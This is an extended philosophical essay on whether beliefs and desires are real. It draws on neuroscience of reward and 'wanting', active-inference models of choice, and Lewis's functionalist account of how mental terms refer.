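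Berridge and Robinson gave rats a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. In some rats it removed up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they reacted normally to sugar. In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues studied mice with a mutation that gave them about 70 per cent more dopamine in the gaps between neurons. These mice set off sooner for a sweet reward and paused less on the way, but their facial reactions to sugar showed no more liking than those of other mice.

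Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", which makes rewards and their cues attractive, and that "liking" depends on other, smaller systems. A passage quoted in *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that they use quotation marks because "wanting" need not involve a conscious goal. According to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, they keep the ordinary word for states that a person could report by saying "I desire that…". So they found something that probably often accompanies the woman's desire for bread, but did not claim to have found the desire itself.

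"Wanting" can also occur without wanting in the ordinary sense. *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value* describes experiments in which pictures of cigarettes led smokers to smoke more even after they had smoked as much as they wanted. Some people with addictions feel a strong compulsion to take a drug even though they expect no pleasure from it.

Edmund Rolls doubts that wanting and liking are as separate as they look. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he proposes that genes specify certain things as rewards, and that the same specification explains both why an animal works for a reward and what it feels when it gets one. This would explain why wanting and liking usually go together. But one specification could still work through two mechanisms, and the dopamine experiments suggest that it does.

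These results count against the idea that wanting something is just expecting pleasure from it. They are much weaker evidence against the existence of desire, because people already knew that a smoker can want a cigarette he will not enjoy.

### A lever that tasted of the Dead Sea

In 2013 Berridge and Mike Robinson tested whether "wanting" depends only on what an animal has learned. A metal lever slid into a rat's cage, and then water about three times as salty as the sea flowed into the rat's mouth, whatever the rat did. A different lever came with sugar water. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and shrink from the salt one. The researchers then gave them drugs that drained sodium from their bodies, a state the rats had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, though intense saltiness had always disgusted them.

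In the simplest models of learning, a cue's value depends on the rewards that have followed it. The salt lever should therefore have stayed repellent until the rats had tasted salt in their new condition and found it good. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* instead proposes that the brain recalculates "wanting" from what the cue predicts and the body's current state. The psychologist Frederick Toates had suggested something similar in the 1980s, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. The response of dopamine neurons to salt also depends on the body's state. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, rats' dopamine neurons fired less than usual when the animals tasted salt, but after sodium depletion they fired more for salt than they had for sugar.

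One could say, in folk-psychological terms, that the rats thought the lever went with salt, came to want salt, and so approached the lever. The two states combined according to what they were about, because the salt lever was the one that changed from repellent to attractive. But the rats also gnawed the metal lever, which did nothing to bring the salt, and the belief and the desire don't by themselves explain that.

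Other experiments with rats come closer to ordinary desire. In 1992 Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for food and then tested them when they were hungry. They pressed more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. They seem to have needed to learn how good the food was when they were hungry, whereas the attraction of the salt lever changed at once. Many psychologists explain such pressing by two links, one between the action and its outcome and another between the outcome and its value. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, call the first link an instrumental belief. So rats may have at least two systems that move them towards food, and these follow different rules.

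### Whether everything has a price

The woman may want bread and also want to stay dry, so when it rains she has to choose. Many neuroscientists think the brain makes such choices by giving every option a value on one scale, often called a common currency. The best-known evidence comes from a 2006 experiment in which Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to two drops of apple juice, but prefers six drops of apple to one of grape. If it chooses each about half the time when offered one drop of grape or four of apple, then a drop of grape is worth four drops of apple to that monkey.

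Padoa-Schioppa and Assad used ratios like this to interpret the firing of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. According to *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, some neurons varied with the value of one of the juices on offer, some with the value of the juice the monkey chose, and others with which juice it chose. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes similar evidence from a study of people, in which activity in part of this region tracked the rate at which they would trade money for a look at attractive faces.

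Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain computes economic values at all. Economists infer values from choices. If a monkey chooses consistently, we can describe its choices by a set of values, but its brain need not have calculated them, just as a planet does not solve the equation that describes its orbit. A neuron whose activity varies with value may instead be responding to something correlated with value, such as how closely the monkey is attending.

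Hayden and Niv also describe ways of choosing that don't need values. A shopper can follow a rule of thumb, such as buying whatever she bought last time. An animal can learn what to do directly, without storing how good each option is, if each success makes it more likely to repeat the choice that led to it. But direct learning doesn't easily explain why the rats approached the salt lever, because approaching it had never brought them anything good. The experiment suggests that brains keep track of outcomes and needs, but not that they rate everything on one scale.

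Experiments that interfere with the orbitofrontal cortex have given mixed results. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, from Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory, weak electrical stimulation biased monkeys' choices between juices, and stronger stimulation disrupted them. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, argue that the region also helps compare the options. But switching off the medial part of the region in rats did not affect their economic choices, according to *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*.

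*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that several other regions carry value signals, and that interfering with them also affects decisions. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, describe the orbitofrontal cortex as a network that makes values. If so, many of its neurons should respond to the ingredients of value rather than to value itself.

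The stimulation experiments are fairly good evidence that something like value affects choices between juices. It is less clear that a single scale of value covers juice, bread, dry clothes and neighbours' approval. Folk psychology doesn't need such a scale. It implies that a person may want bread more than dry clothes, but not that she wants it exactly three times as much.

Even if the brain computes values, a value alone is not a desire, because a desire is for something in particular. A neuron that signals the value of whichever juice a monkey chose may fire equally for one drop of grape juice and four of apple, so its firing does not show which juice the monkey wants. Neurons that signal the value of only one juice are closer to desires, because their firing reflects how much the monkey values that particular juice.

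### Desires as predictions

Some theorists think that the brain needs only predictions. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and tries to reduce the difference between prediction and signal, either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry and so expects itself to press. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind much of this work, has called the result a "desert landscape" because the theory does without goals and rewards.

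Critics ask why a hungry animal doesn't just revise its prediction that it will be well fed. The usual answer is that some predictions, including this one, are too stubborn to revise. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, call this the optimistic version of the theory. They adopt an objection from the philosopher Colin Klein. If "when I am thirsty, I drink water" is too stubborn to revise, a woman can't easily give it up when she learns that the water is contaminated. If she can revise it, going thirsty for a long time might just teach her that she doesn't drink when she is thirsty.

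Yon and colleagues object that one prediction can't be both a belief and a desire. Suppose a man reaches for a mug. To move his hand, his brain has to predict that the hand is already on the mug and give little weight to the signals that it isn't. But people notice where their hands are as they reach, and correct the movement if something disturbs it. He seems to need one state for where his hand is and another for where he wants it. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same difficulty about speech, which people also monitor and correct.

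Since 2015 Friston and others have developed models that choose between courses of action, or policies, by comparing what each would probably bring about with a set of "preferred outcomes". Each policy gets a score, its expected free energy, and the lowest score is best. The score is the sum of two quantities, risk and ambiguity. Ambiguity is high if the policy would lead to observations that leave the agent unsure how things stand. Risk measures how far the probable outcomes are from the preferred ones. If Q(o) is the probability of outcome o under a policy, and C(o) is the probability that the model's preferences give it, then

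risk = the sum over outcomes of Q(o) × ln(Q(o) / C(o))

Suppose the woman can go to the shop or stay at home, and the only outcomes are having bread and not having it. She will be able to see which has happened, so ambiguity is zero. She thinks she has a 0.8 chance of getting bread if she goes and no chance if she stays. Her preferences give bread 0.9 and no bread 0.1. Then

risk of going = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04

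risk of staying = 1 × ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30

Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, gives the rule that turns scores into choices: the logarithm of a policy's probability is proportional to the negative of its expected free energy. In the simplest case, the probability of going to the shop is e^(−0.04) / (e^(−0.04) + e^(−2.30)), or about 0.91. The table shows what happens if she learns that the shop has closed, or if she has just eaten and would rather not have bread in the house.

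| Situation | Chance of bread if she goes | Preference for bread | Score for going | Score for staying | Probability that she goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants bread and thinks the shop sells it | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| She wants bread and thinks the shop has closed | 0 | 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| She does not want bread and thinks the shop sells it | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

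When the shop closes, she is as likely to go as to stay only because the example leaves out the effort of walking there. News about the shop changes the chance of getting bread but not her preference for it, while eating lunch does the opposite. The model therefore contains one number that behaves like part of a belief and another that behaves like part of a desire.

### Whether the predictions are desires

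Some of the people who build these models deny that the models contain desires. In a 2022 textbook quoted by Junker and colleagues, Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston write that an agent's preference becomes simply a belief about what it expects to do and encounter. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" here is a technical term for any set of probabilities, and that whether the probabilities amount to a belief or a desire depends on how the model uses them. The preferences in the model work like the shopping list in Anscombe's example, since the agent acts to bring the world into line with them. An agent that prefers to see red can explore a world in which everything is blue, learn correctly that everything is blue, and still prefer red.

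Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*. They accept that models of how the brain controls movement need not include desires, but find that models of decision-making have terms for both what an agent desires and how strongly it desires it. They simulated an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons. They think the models can improve on folk psychology by separating the drive to find things out from the drive to get rewards.

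This defence works only if preferences can change independently of beliefs. In 2021 Noor Sajid and colleagues proposed that an agent learns what it prefers from what it often encounters, much as it learns what to expect. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti, and eats it for the rest of its life. In Sajid's simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal began to seek out obstacles. Learning preferences this way removes the difference between liking something and being used to it.

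Defenders of predictive processing still disagree about what to conclude about desire. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, think that feelings supply the missing motivation by registering how far things are from what keeps a person's body and way of life going. Krupnik argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary, but describes desire as a process that governs deliberate, felt choices. *Active Inference* (2026), which is about AI agents, treats these models as keeping the division.

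Nobody has yet shown that brains work as any of these models do, and some theorists think one could describe almost any system that holds itself together, even an oil drop, as if it were minimising free energy. The models explained choice better when their designers added something that works like a desire, whatever they called it. Even a model that explained choice by predictions alone might not eliminate desires, because one could say, as the philosopher Andy Clark does, that desires are webs of predictions.

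### Desires as states of the reward system

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder has proposed an account of what desires are in the brain. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he argued that of three things that go with desire (motivation, pleasure and reward), reward is the essential one. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) explains the version that Schroeder later developed with Nomy Arpaly. On this version, to want something for its own sake is to have a brain that treats it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning.

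In Wolfram Schultz's experiments with monkeys, a light came on, and a monkey that then pressed the correct lever got juice. At first the monkeys' dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. On the usual interpretation, these neurons signal that things are going better than expected. An unexpected reward produces the signal, and so does a cue that makes the animal expect a reward.

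For Schroeder, a standing desire is a connection in this system. Even when asleep, the woman wants bread if her brain would produce more of the learning signal when it represented her as having some. The theory does not count every urge as a desire. Pober mentions Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees but gets no pleasure from doing so and can't say why he does it. If turning on radios isn't a reward for him, he doesn't want them on, according to Schroeder's theory.

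A reviewer of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that the ordinary word "reward" implies something one deserves or has worked for, so a discovery about what triggers learning may not be about rewards, or therefore about desires. A more serious difficulty is that the learning signal is simple. It can be stronger or weaker, but it could be the same for a loaf of bread as for a friend's smile, whereas desires are much more specific. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, though they were the same woman.

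Schroeder answers that a desire gets its content from the representation to which the reward system responds. The system receives input from the parts of the brain that represent things in perception and thought. Oedipus's reward system could respond to the thought of Jocasta as the queen but not to the thought of her as his mother. This is a good answer if the brain has representations that specific. But on this account the reward system does not explain content, and Schroeder has to rely on one of the theories of natural content that Rosenberg rejects.

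It also doesn't fully settle what a person wants. Pober describes Marge, who expects to hate frogs' legs, tries them to please her host and loves them. On Schroeder's theory, she seems to have wanted frogs' legs all along. A defender of the theory can say she wanted something that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frogs' legs do. Pober finds it more natural to say she had no such desire until she tasted them, and identifies desires with the system's expectations of reward instead.

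Pober's change matters for addiction. On one interpretation of the evidence, drugs make the system predict more reward than it gets. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that the extra motivation this causes is not part of what the addict desires, so it can reduce blame, whereas Pober counts it as part of the desire. Pober also notes that scientists dispute whether dopamine neurons compute reward at all; Berridge, for one, interprets them differently. Even if they do, the salt experiment suggests that the system can't be relying only on past rewards.

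### One desire or several

This research gives little support to the claim that there are no desires. Neuroscientists have found physical states that move animals towards particular things, vary with what the animals need, and combine with what they have learned. Evidence of this kind is stronger for desire than for belief. Changing dopamine alters how hard an animal will work for a reward, but no one has found a comparable way to change how firmly it believes something.

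Desire may not be a single kind of state. A craving triggered by a cue, a rat's pressing a lever for food it has learned to value, and the woman's wish that her daughter will pass an exam probably depend on partly different mechanisms. Psychologists may do better to study these separately. That would dissolve desire as a single kind without eliminating it, since the woman would still want her daughter to pass. The ordinary idea of desire also needs some revision, because the strength of an urge can have little relation to what a person expects to enjoy or would say she wants.

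If Schroeder is right that desires get their contents from the same representations that beliefs use, then either both have content or neither does. If nothing in the woman's brain represented bread, dopamine might still make her restless and send her out of the house, but she would not want bread.

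## The argument that beliefs are real because they correspond to physical states

Neuroscientists who study motivation have found physical states that do much of what people expect desires to do. Some realists would say that nobody had to wait for such discoveries. If the mind is physical, something in the woman's brain must be responsible for her wanting bread and thinking that the shop sells it, and her brain certainly exists. The argument goes like this:

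1. Whenever someone truly believes or wants something, some physical state of that person is responsible.
2. That physical state is real.
3. People may be mistaken about the state's content, but their mistakes do not stop the words "belief" and "desire" from referring to it.
4. So beliefs and desires are real.

Someone who argues that beliefs are real because they correspond to physical states can accept most of the evidence that people misjudge their own minds. But the same reasoning may also support false conclusions.

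### Why a physical state is not enough

The word "truly" could make the argument circular. An eliminativist thinks that nobody has ever truly believed anything, and so can agree that a physical state is responsible whenever someone does, just as a person who doubts that ghosts exist can agree that every ghost is dead. The argument therefore has to start with cases in which people would ordinarily say that someone has a belief. If all the neighbours say the woman believes that the shop sells bread, for example, something in her brain explains the behaviour that leads them to say so.

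Eliminativists also accept that physical states lie behind the behaviour we explain by beliefs. But if that were enough to make beliefs real, demons would have been real too, since something physical, perhaps abnormal electrical activity in the brain, lay behind the fits that villagers blamed on them. If mistakes never stop a word from referring to the state behind the behaviour, then "demon" referred to that electrical activity. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether "belief" refers to a physical state even if people are wrong about what beliefs are.

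Materialism doesn't imply that each belief corresponds to a particular brain state. Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), compares the mind with a picture on a grid of a million spots, each light or dark. The picture is real, but there is nothing to it beyond the spots, because it could not differ unless some of them did. Lewis thinks that the mind depends on physical things in the same way, so that for any mental state there are physical conditions that would guarantee it. But the grid also has an enormous number of features that nobody would name, each a long list of unrelated arrangements of spots. Perhaps the physical condition behind "She believes that the shop sells bread" is also such a list. Lewis thinks it must be simpler, because people can detect beliefs in one another and could not detect a feature that was only a miscellaneous list. That is a fair reason to expect some pattern,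 but the pattern might be in what people do rather than in any one state of their brains.

The lack of a neat match between beliefs and physical states doesn't show that beliefs are unreal. Egan points out that quantum physics doesn't vindicate the everyday idea of middle-sized objects, but it doesn't follow that there are no tables or chairs.

### Identity of kinds and of single states

Materialists who say that beliefs are brain states may be claiming either a "type" identity or a "token" identity. If the identity is between types, believing that the shop sells bread is a certain kind of neural state, and everyone who believes it is in a state of that kind. A token identity, like the one Davidson defended, holds between particular cases. One person's belief that the shop sells bread is a state of her brain, her neighbour's is a state of his, and the two states may have no neural features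 in common.

The correspondence argument as it stands requires only token identity, meaning that each particular belief is identical to some physical state. This makes the argument easy to accept but also weak, since someone who believes in demons could make the same claim about them.

Lewis defends identities between kinds of mental state and kinds of physical state, but restricts them. Pain in humans may be one kind of physical state and pain in Martians another. In general, mental state M in creatures of kind K is physical state P, and K can be as narrow as a single person. Lewis also warns against seeing differences where there are none. Suppose two calculators of the same design each have a switch that selects the register for the carried digit. If one carries a seven in register A and the other in register B, they are still in the same state, because in both the seven is in the register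 the switch selects. Neuroscientists who found the same belief in different places in two brains might similarly be missing a description that fits both.

Lewis has a further reason for preferring kinds. Pain tends, as part of its role, to prevent people from giving their full attention to anything else. One cannot describe this as a relation between two particular events, because the prevented event never happened. Beliefs prevent things too. If the woman stays at home because she thinks the shop is shut, her belief prevents walks of a certain kind, since there is no particular walk that it stopped.

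### Filling a role nearly enough

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) improves on bare correspondence by offering a test for whether a physical state deserves the name "belief". He explains it with a story in which a detective tells the people in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room and gave him a lead pipe, and so on. The listeners learn what the names X, Y and Z mean only from this account. If they then discover that it is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of nobody else, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

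Write T[x, y, z] for the whole story with blanks where the names were, and read ∃ as "there is". The story implies

∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z]

or "there are three people who did all this". Logicians call this the Ramsey sentence of the story, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (not the Ramsey who wrote about connectionism). The names then mean

(X, Y, Z) = the only x, y, z such that T[x, y, z]

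In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis divides any theory with new terms into two parts, a claim that certain things exist and a decision about what to call them.

Lewis proposes to treat folk psychology as the story, and "belief", "desire" and "pain" as the names. The platitudes that everyone knows about these states, and knows that everyone else knows, describe a role for each. An identity then follows by simple logic:

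The woman's belief = the state that fills role R (from the meaning of the word)

Brain state P = the state that fills role R (from neuroscience)

So the woman's belief = brain state P

If the detective got one small thing wrong, and Y went to the attic at 11:37 instead of 11:17, the story is strictly true of nobody. But Lewis thinks the names still refer to Plum, Peacock and Mustard, because the story is nearly true of them. The names refer to nothing only if the story comes nowhere near being true of anyone. He therefore proposes that a state need satisfy only most of the platitudes of folk psychology.

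The table shows how this might work for the woman's belief that the shop sells bread. The seven platitudes are only a sample. The answers in the second column depend on the assumption that someone could build a network that stores facts with as much overlap as Network A but handles as many as a person does.

| Platitude | A sentence in the brain | Weights in a large network | A mere habit of walking to the shop |
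|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the shop sells bread usually produces it | Yes | Yes | No |
| It sends her to the shop if she wants bread, and not otherwise | Yes | Yes | No |
| It usually leads her to say that the shop sells bread, if someone asks | Yes | Yes | No |
| It lasts while she sleeps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She relies on it in working out other things, such as whether to bake | Yes | Yes | No |
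| She could lose it and keep nearly all her beliefs | Yes | No | Yes |
| She always knows that she has it | No | No | No |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 2 |

To satisfy most of the seven platitudes, a state must satisfy at least four, and 64 combinations of platitudes would do. The inner sentence and the weights both satisfy enough to be the woman's belief, but the habit does not. If the threshold were six, the weights would not qualify, and if it were seven, there would be no beliefs at all. Lewis doesn't name a number. He thinks people have never decided exactly how well a state must deserve a name to get it.

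The test also explains what is wrong with the argument for demons. According to the platitudes about demons, they are spirits, enter people from outside, have purposes of their own, leave when a priest commands them to, and cause fits. Abnormal electrical activity satisfies only the last of these platitudes.

Counting platitudes is a crude way to measure how close folk psychology comes to being true of something, because splitting one platitude in two could change the total. Lewis says that being nearly true of something is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". By 1994 he also thought that one could not find the principles of folk psychology just by collecting platitudes, because people know it as they know the grammar of their language, without being able to state its rules.

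Lewis also allows that some platitudes matter more than others, and that one might matter so much that a state without it would not even come close to being a belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon effectively treat the separateness of beliefs as essential in this way, so the weights would not count as beliefs however many other platitudes they satisfied. Lewis's account cannot show that they are wrong, but it implies that they have to establish a claim about what people mean by "belief", not about the brain.

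The platitudes define belief and desire partly by their relations to each other, so Lewis holds that either all mental terms refer to something or none do. Jenson would drop belief from cognitive science but keep desire, which would require rejecting Lewis's claim or finding a new account of what desires combine with. Two different states might also each nearly fill the role of belief. Perhaps one guides where a child looks and another guides her answers. In 1972 Lewis would have said that "belief" then refers to nothing, but by 1994 he preferred the less alarming view that the word would be ambiguous.

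### Jackson and Pettit's defence

Jackson and Pettit think this kind of functionalism makes it very likely that beliefs exist. They look for the roles of belief and desire in how people interpret one another. People work out what someone believes and wants from their behaviour and situation, then use this to predict what they will do in other situations. This practice implicitly defines belief and desire. People have beliefs because their behaviour fits the pattern very well, unlike the Taj Mahal, which does nothing that fits it.

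On this view, neuroscientists may one day explain completely why the woman went to the shop, and their explanation will include her belief, because one of the states it describes will play the belief's role. Jackson and Pettit's argument relies on the idea that folk psychology is a theory. They find this ironic, because eliminativists usually emphasise that idea to suggest that folk psychology could be false. They agree that any theory can be radically mistaken about something.

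Their evidence is strong partly because their theory is modest. If having a belief only means behaving in ways that fit the situation, ordinary observation is enough to show that people have beliefs. But Egan's robot, whose limbs Martians move by remote control, would also behave this way, and it has no beliefs of its own. If beliefs must be causes inside the person, as Egan and Lewis both assume, behaviour is only indirect evidence for them. It is still good evidence, because almost nobody thinks people's limbs are controlled remotely, but it is weaker evidence that each belief is a distinct inner state.

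Lewis himself doubts that each belief is a separate physical state. Suppose a piece of paper records that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, two suburbs of Melbourne. If the paper is a list of sentences, a strip torn from it might carry only that information. If it is a map, any scrap that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy will also show something of their sizes and shapes and whether they touch. Lewis thinks folk psychology leaves open whether the mind represents things as lists do or as maps do. If it is like a map, he says, "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", and people have beliefs the way they have the blues or the shivers.

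The correspondence argument begins by assigning a physical state to each thing that someone believes. If a woman's beliefs are stored like a map, she has one large state according to which the shop sells bread, the church is next door and the river is to the north. Lewis thinks one could still say that she went out because she believed that the shop sells bread, but only if this means that she has a system of beliefs according to which the shop sells bread. One could not also say that the single belief fills a causal role. So the argument is safer as a claim about a person's whole system of beliefs than as a claim about each belief.

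### Whether mistakes stop a word from referring

Lewis's account is a descriptive theory, on which a word refers to whatever fits, or nearly fits, what people associate with it. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that many words work differently. People applied the word "whale" to certain animals, and it refers to animals of that kind even though many who used it thought whales were fish. On such a causal theory, what the word refers to depends more on its connection with whales than on what people thought about them.

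Lycan relies on this idea when he proposes to keep using "belief" for whatever psychologists discover. He thinks the word points dimly to a real kind of state that they have yet to describe properly. This is the strongest support for the claim that mistakes about content don't matter. Even if neuroscientists found that the woman's state is not a sentence, is not separate from her other beliefs and often escapes her notice, it would still be what people had been calling her belief.

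But a causal theory with no descriptive part would imply that demons exist, since the villagers also applied their word to a man whose fits had a real cause. More generally, anything one points at belongs to many kinds. A whale is also a mammal and an animal, and the woman's state might be a memory trace, a pattern of synapses and a cause of walking. Pointing at it and calling it a belief doesn't determine which of these kinds the word refers to. To rule out the wrong ones, people need some idea of what sort of thing they mean, and there may be nothing there that fits it.

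The term "dephlogisticated air" is a useful test because it seems to lie between "whale" and "demon". In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas, now known as oxygen, in which candles burned brightly. He concluded that the gas was air without phlogiston, which could therefore absorb a great deal of phlogiston from a burning candle. Philip Kitcher argued that Priestley's term referred to different things on different occasions. When Priestley reported breathing dephlogisticated air and feeling unusually light afterwards, he was referring to the gas in his apparatus, which was oxygen. When he meant whatever is left after phlogiston is removed from air, he was referring to nothing, since there is no phlogiston to remove. Lewis thinks it is indeterminate whether the term refers to oxygen or to nothing.

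If "belief" works as Kitcher thinks Priestley's term did, a neighbour who says "It was her belief about the shop that sent her out" may refer to a state of the woman's brain, while a philosopher who says "Beliefs are sentences in the head" may refer to nothing. Many everyday remarks about beliefs would then be true even if the theories people built on them were false. That would give realists part of what they want, but "There are beliefs" could be true in one conversation and false in another, and it isn't obvious which kind this dispute is.

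Stich, in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), explains why he came to doubt that a theory of reference could decide such cases. The theory might be an account of ordinary people's judgements about what words refer to. People have fairly clear judgements about whales, but none about what "belief" would refer to if some surprising theory of memory were true. Or the theory might describe a relation between words and things that is useful to linguists or historians of science. There could be several such relations, and one might link "belief" to a brain state while another links it to nothing. Lycan disagreed with Stich about belief but praised the book's investigation of why scientists keep some entities and eliminate others.

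Stich's doubts seem justified for cases in the middle, but some cases, such as whales and demons, are not. The platitudes in the table give some reason to think that the woman's state is closer to the whale case, provided that it has content.

### Whether realism could be false

Witold Hensel argues in *Studia Semiotyczne* that causal theories have made realism about beliefs almost impossible to refute, and so hardly worth asserting. In the pattern he describes, a realist says what beliefs are like, and a critic shows that nothing in the brain is like that. Another realist then replies that the critic has refuted only one conception of belief, and that beliefs need not have the feature in question.

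One of Hensel's examples is John Heil's reply to Ramsey, Stich and Garon that beliefs need not be separate. Another is Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum's reply to critics who, like Jenson, expect a person's words and actions to reveal one mostly consistent set of beliefs. They answered that the mind may store beliefs in fragments, so that a man has one representation that Marty loves cheesecake and another that Marty hates it, and acts sometimes on one and sometimes on the other. Each reply may be correct. But if "belief" refers to its kind whatever that kind is like, no finding could count against realism, and Hensel asks why anyone should then care whether realism is true.

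Paul Churchland, the best-known eliminativist, thinks that the brain represents the world and that these representations cause behaviour. If a belief is any inner state that has content and causes behaviour, he is a realist about beliefs. Hensel thinks this apparent contradiction disappears because Churchland denies the existence of the states that folk psychology describes, not of every state that someone might call a belief. Hensel therefore recommends returning to Fodor's requirement that beliefs behave roughly as the generalisations of folk psychology describe.

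Giving up features once attributed to a thing can be legitimate, as the case of light shows. But physicists also kept much of what people had thought, since light still travels from lamps, bounces off mirrors and lets people see. Realists about beliefs can meet Hensel's challenge by saying in advance which platitudes they would not give up. Lewis's account requires this, because it implies that there would be no beliefs if nothing came close enough to the role. Realism could then be refuted, so evidence in its favour would give it some support.

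Hensel also doubts that the reality of beliefs can be defended by calling belief a natural kind. On strict accounts, natural kinds have sharp boundaries and a hidden essence, and even water may not qualify. On more relaxed accounts, a category qualifies if it supports successful generalisations. But doctors relied for well over a thousand years on a medical theory that included the choleric personality, and by the standards of the time this category gave them useful predictions. Hensel suggests that if beliefs are real because the category of belief supports predictions, choleric personalities may be real too.

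### False, inexact and absent content

The correspondence argument allows for errors about content, but there are three quite different things that a realist might be conceding here.

The content of the woman's belief may be false, as when the shop has closed and she hasn't heard. This doesn't count against the belief being real, since only a state with content can be false. Other people's mistakes about what she believes don't count against it either. If a neighbour says she thinks the shop sells cakes when she thinks it sells bread, he has misdescribed a belief she really has.

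The content may instead be inexact, in that no sentence captures it perfectly. Sentences may describe it much as numbers describe weight. Robert Matthews defends a detailed version of this view in *The Measure of Mind* (2007). Lewis suggests the comparison in a footnote, but prefers to say that a single state of belief relates people to propositions as temperature relates objects to numbers. Churchland also compared propositions with numbers, though only to argue that folk psychology has laws like those of physics.

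The mathematics of measurement shows what the comparison could do for a realist. Write w(a) for the number that a scale gives to object a. A scale for weight has to satisfy two conditions:

w(a) > w(b) if and only if a is heavier than b

w(a and b together) = w(a) + w(b)

If one weight scale satisfies these conditions, so does any scale that multiplies all its numbers by the same positive amount. A bag of flour can weigh 3 kilograms or about 6.6 pounds. Neither number is inside the flour, and neither is the true one, but on every such scale the flour really is one and a half times as heavy as a 2-kilogram bag. In Celsius, 20 degrees looks like twice 10 degrees, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, so "twice as hot" in this sense reflects only the choice of scale.

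Propositions may describe people's states in a similar way. We describe the woman's state with "that the shop sells bread", but "that one can buy bread there" might do as well. The choice between them may reflect our language and not her brain. Horgan and Woodward go further and treat "believes that the shop sells bread" as a single complex description, like "weighs three kilograms", which need not relate the woman to a proposition at all.

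Everyday ascriptions of belief may also be approximate, like weights rounded to the nearest kilogram. Krzysztof Posłajko, a critic of realism, imagines a scholar of American presidents and a distracted student who both believe that John F. Kennedy went to Harvard. Their knowledge, habits and feelings about Kennedy differ so much that Posłajko doubts their states have anything important in common. Amir Horowitz replies in *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation* (2025) that everyday ascriptions often give only part of a belief's content. One could describe the scholar's belief more fully, and two people whose beliefs match when fully described probably share a functional state. Horowitz thinks that if no fuller description is available, the two beliefs dispose people to the same behaviour, once one sets aside the effects of their other beliefs.

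Inexact content of this kind does not defeat the realist argument, just as the choice between pounds and kilograms does not make weight unreal. But for weight, the two conditions state exactly which relations among objects the numbers have to match, and nobody has stated conditions for belief that are nearly so exact. People fail to draw many conclusions that follow from what they believe, so the conditions cannot simply require logical relations among propositions to match people's tendency to infer one thing from another. Until someone states better conditions, realists cannot say precisely how much of a belief sentence describes the believer and how much reflects the scale used to describe them.

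The most serious possibility is that the states have no content, which is Horowitz's own view. He accepts that inner states cause behaviour and that successful ascriptions of beliefs reveal something about how these states are organised, but he denies that the states are about anything. De Brigard describes how realists argue from the success of folk psychology to its truth. Horowitz, following Kitcher and others, replies that a theory's success supports only the parts responsible for that success. He thinks that in this case the responsible part is logical structure. Suppose the woman has one state of the form "if A then B" and another of the form A, and together they cause a state of the form B. This sequence has the form of good reasoning whether or not A is about a light in a shop window.

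Structure seems to explain part of folk psychology's success, but probably not all of it. If the friend who sent the woman to Mill Road had said Station Road instead, she would have gone there, but her state would have had the same logical form. To explain why she ends up in one street and not the other, we have to include something that connects each state with a particular street. Horowitz can say that this connection is merely causal, and that a state can be causally connected with a street without being about it. But on theories such as Shea's, a state gets its content from a connection that helps explain why she gets where she is going. Lewis would say something similar, since he thinks states get their contents by filling the roles that folk psychology describes.

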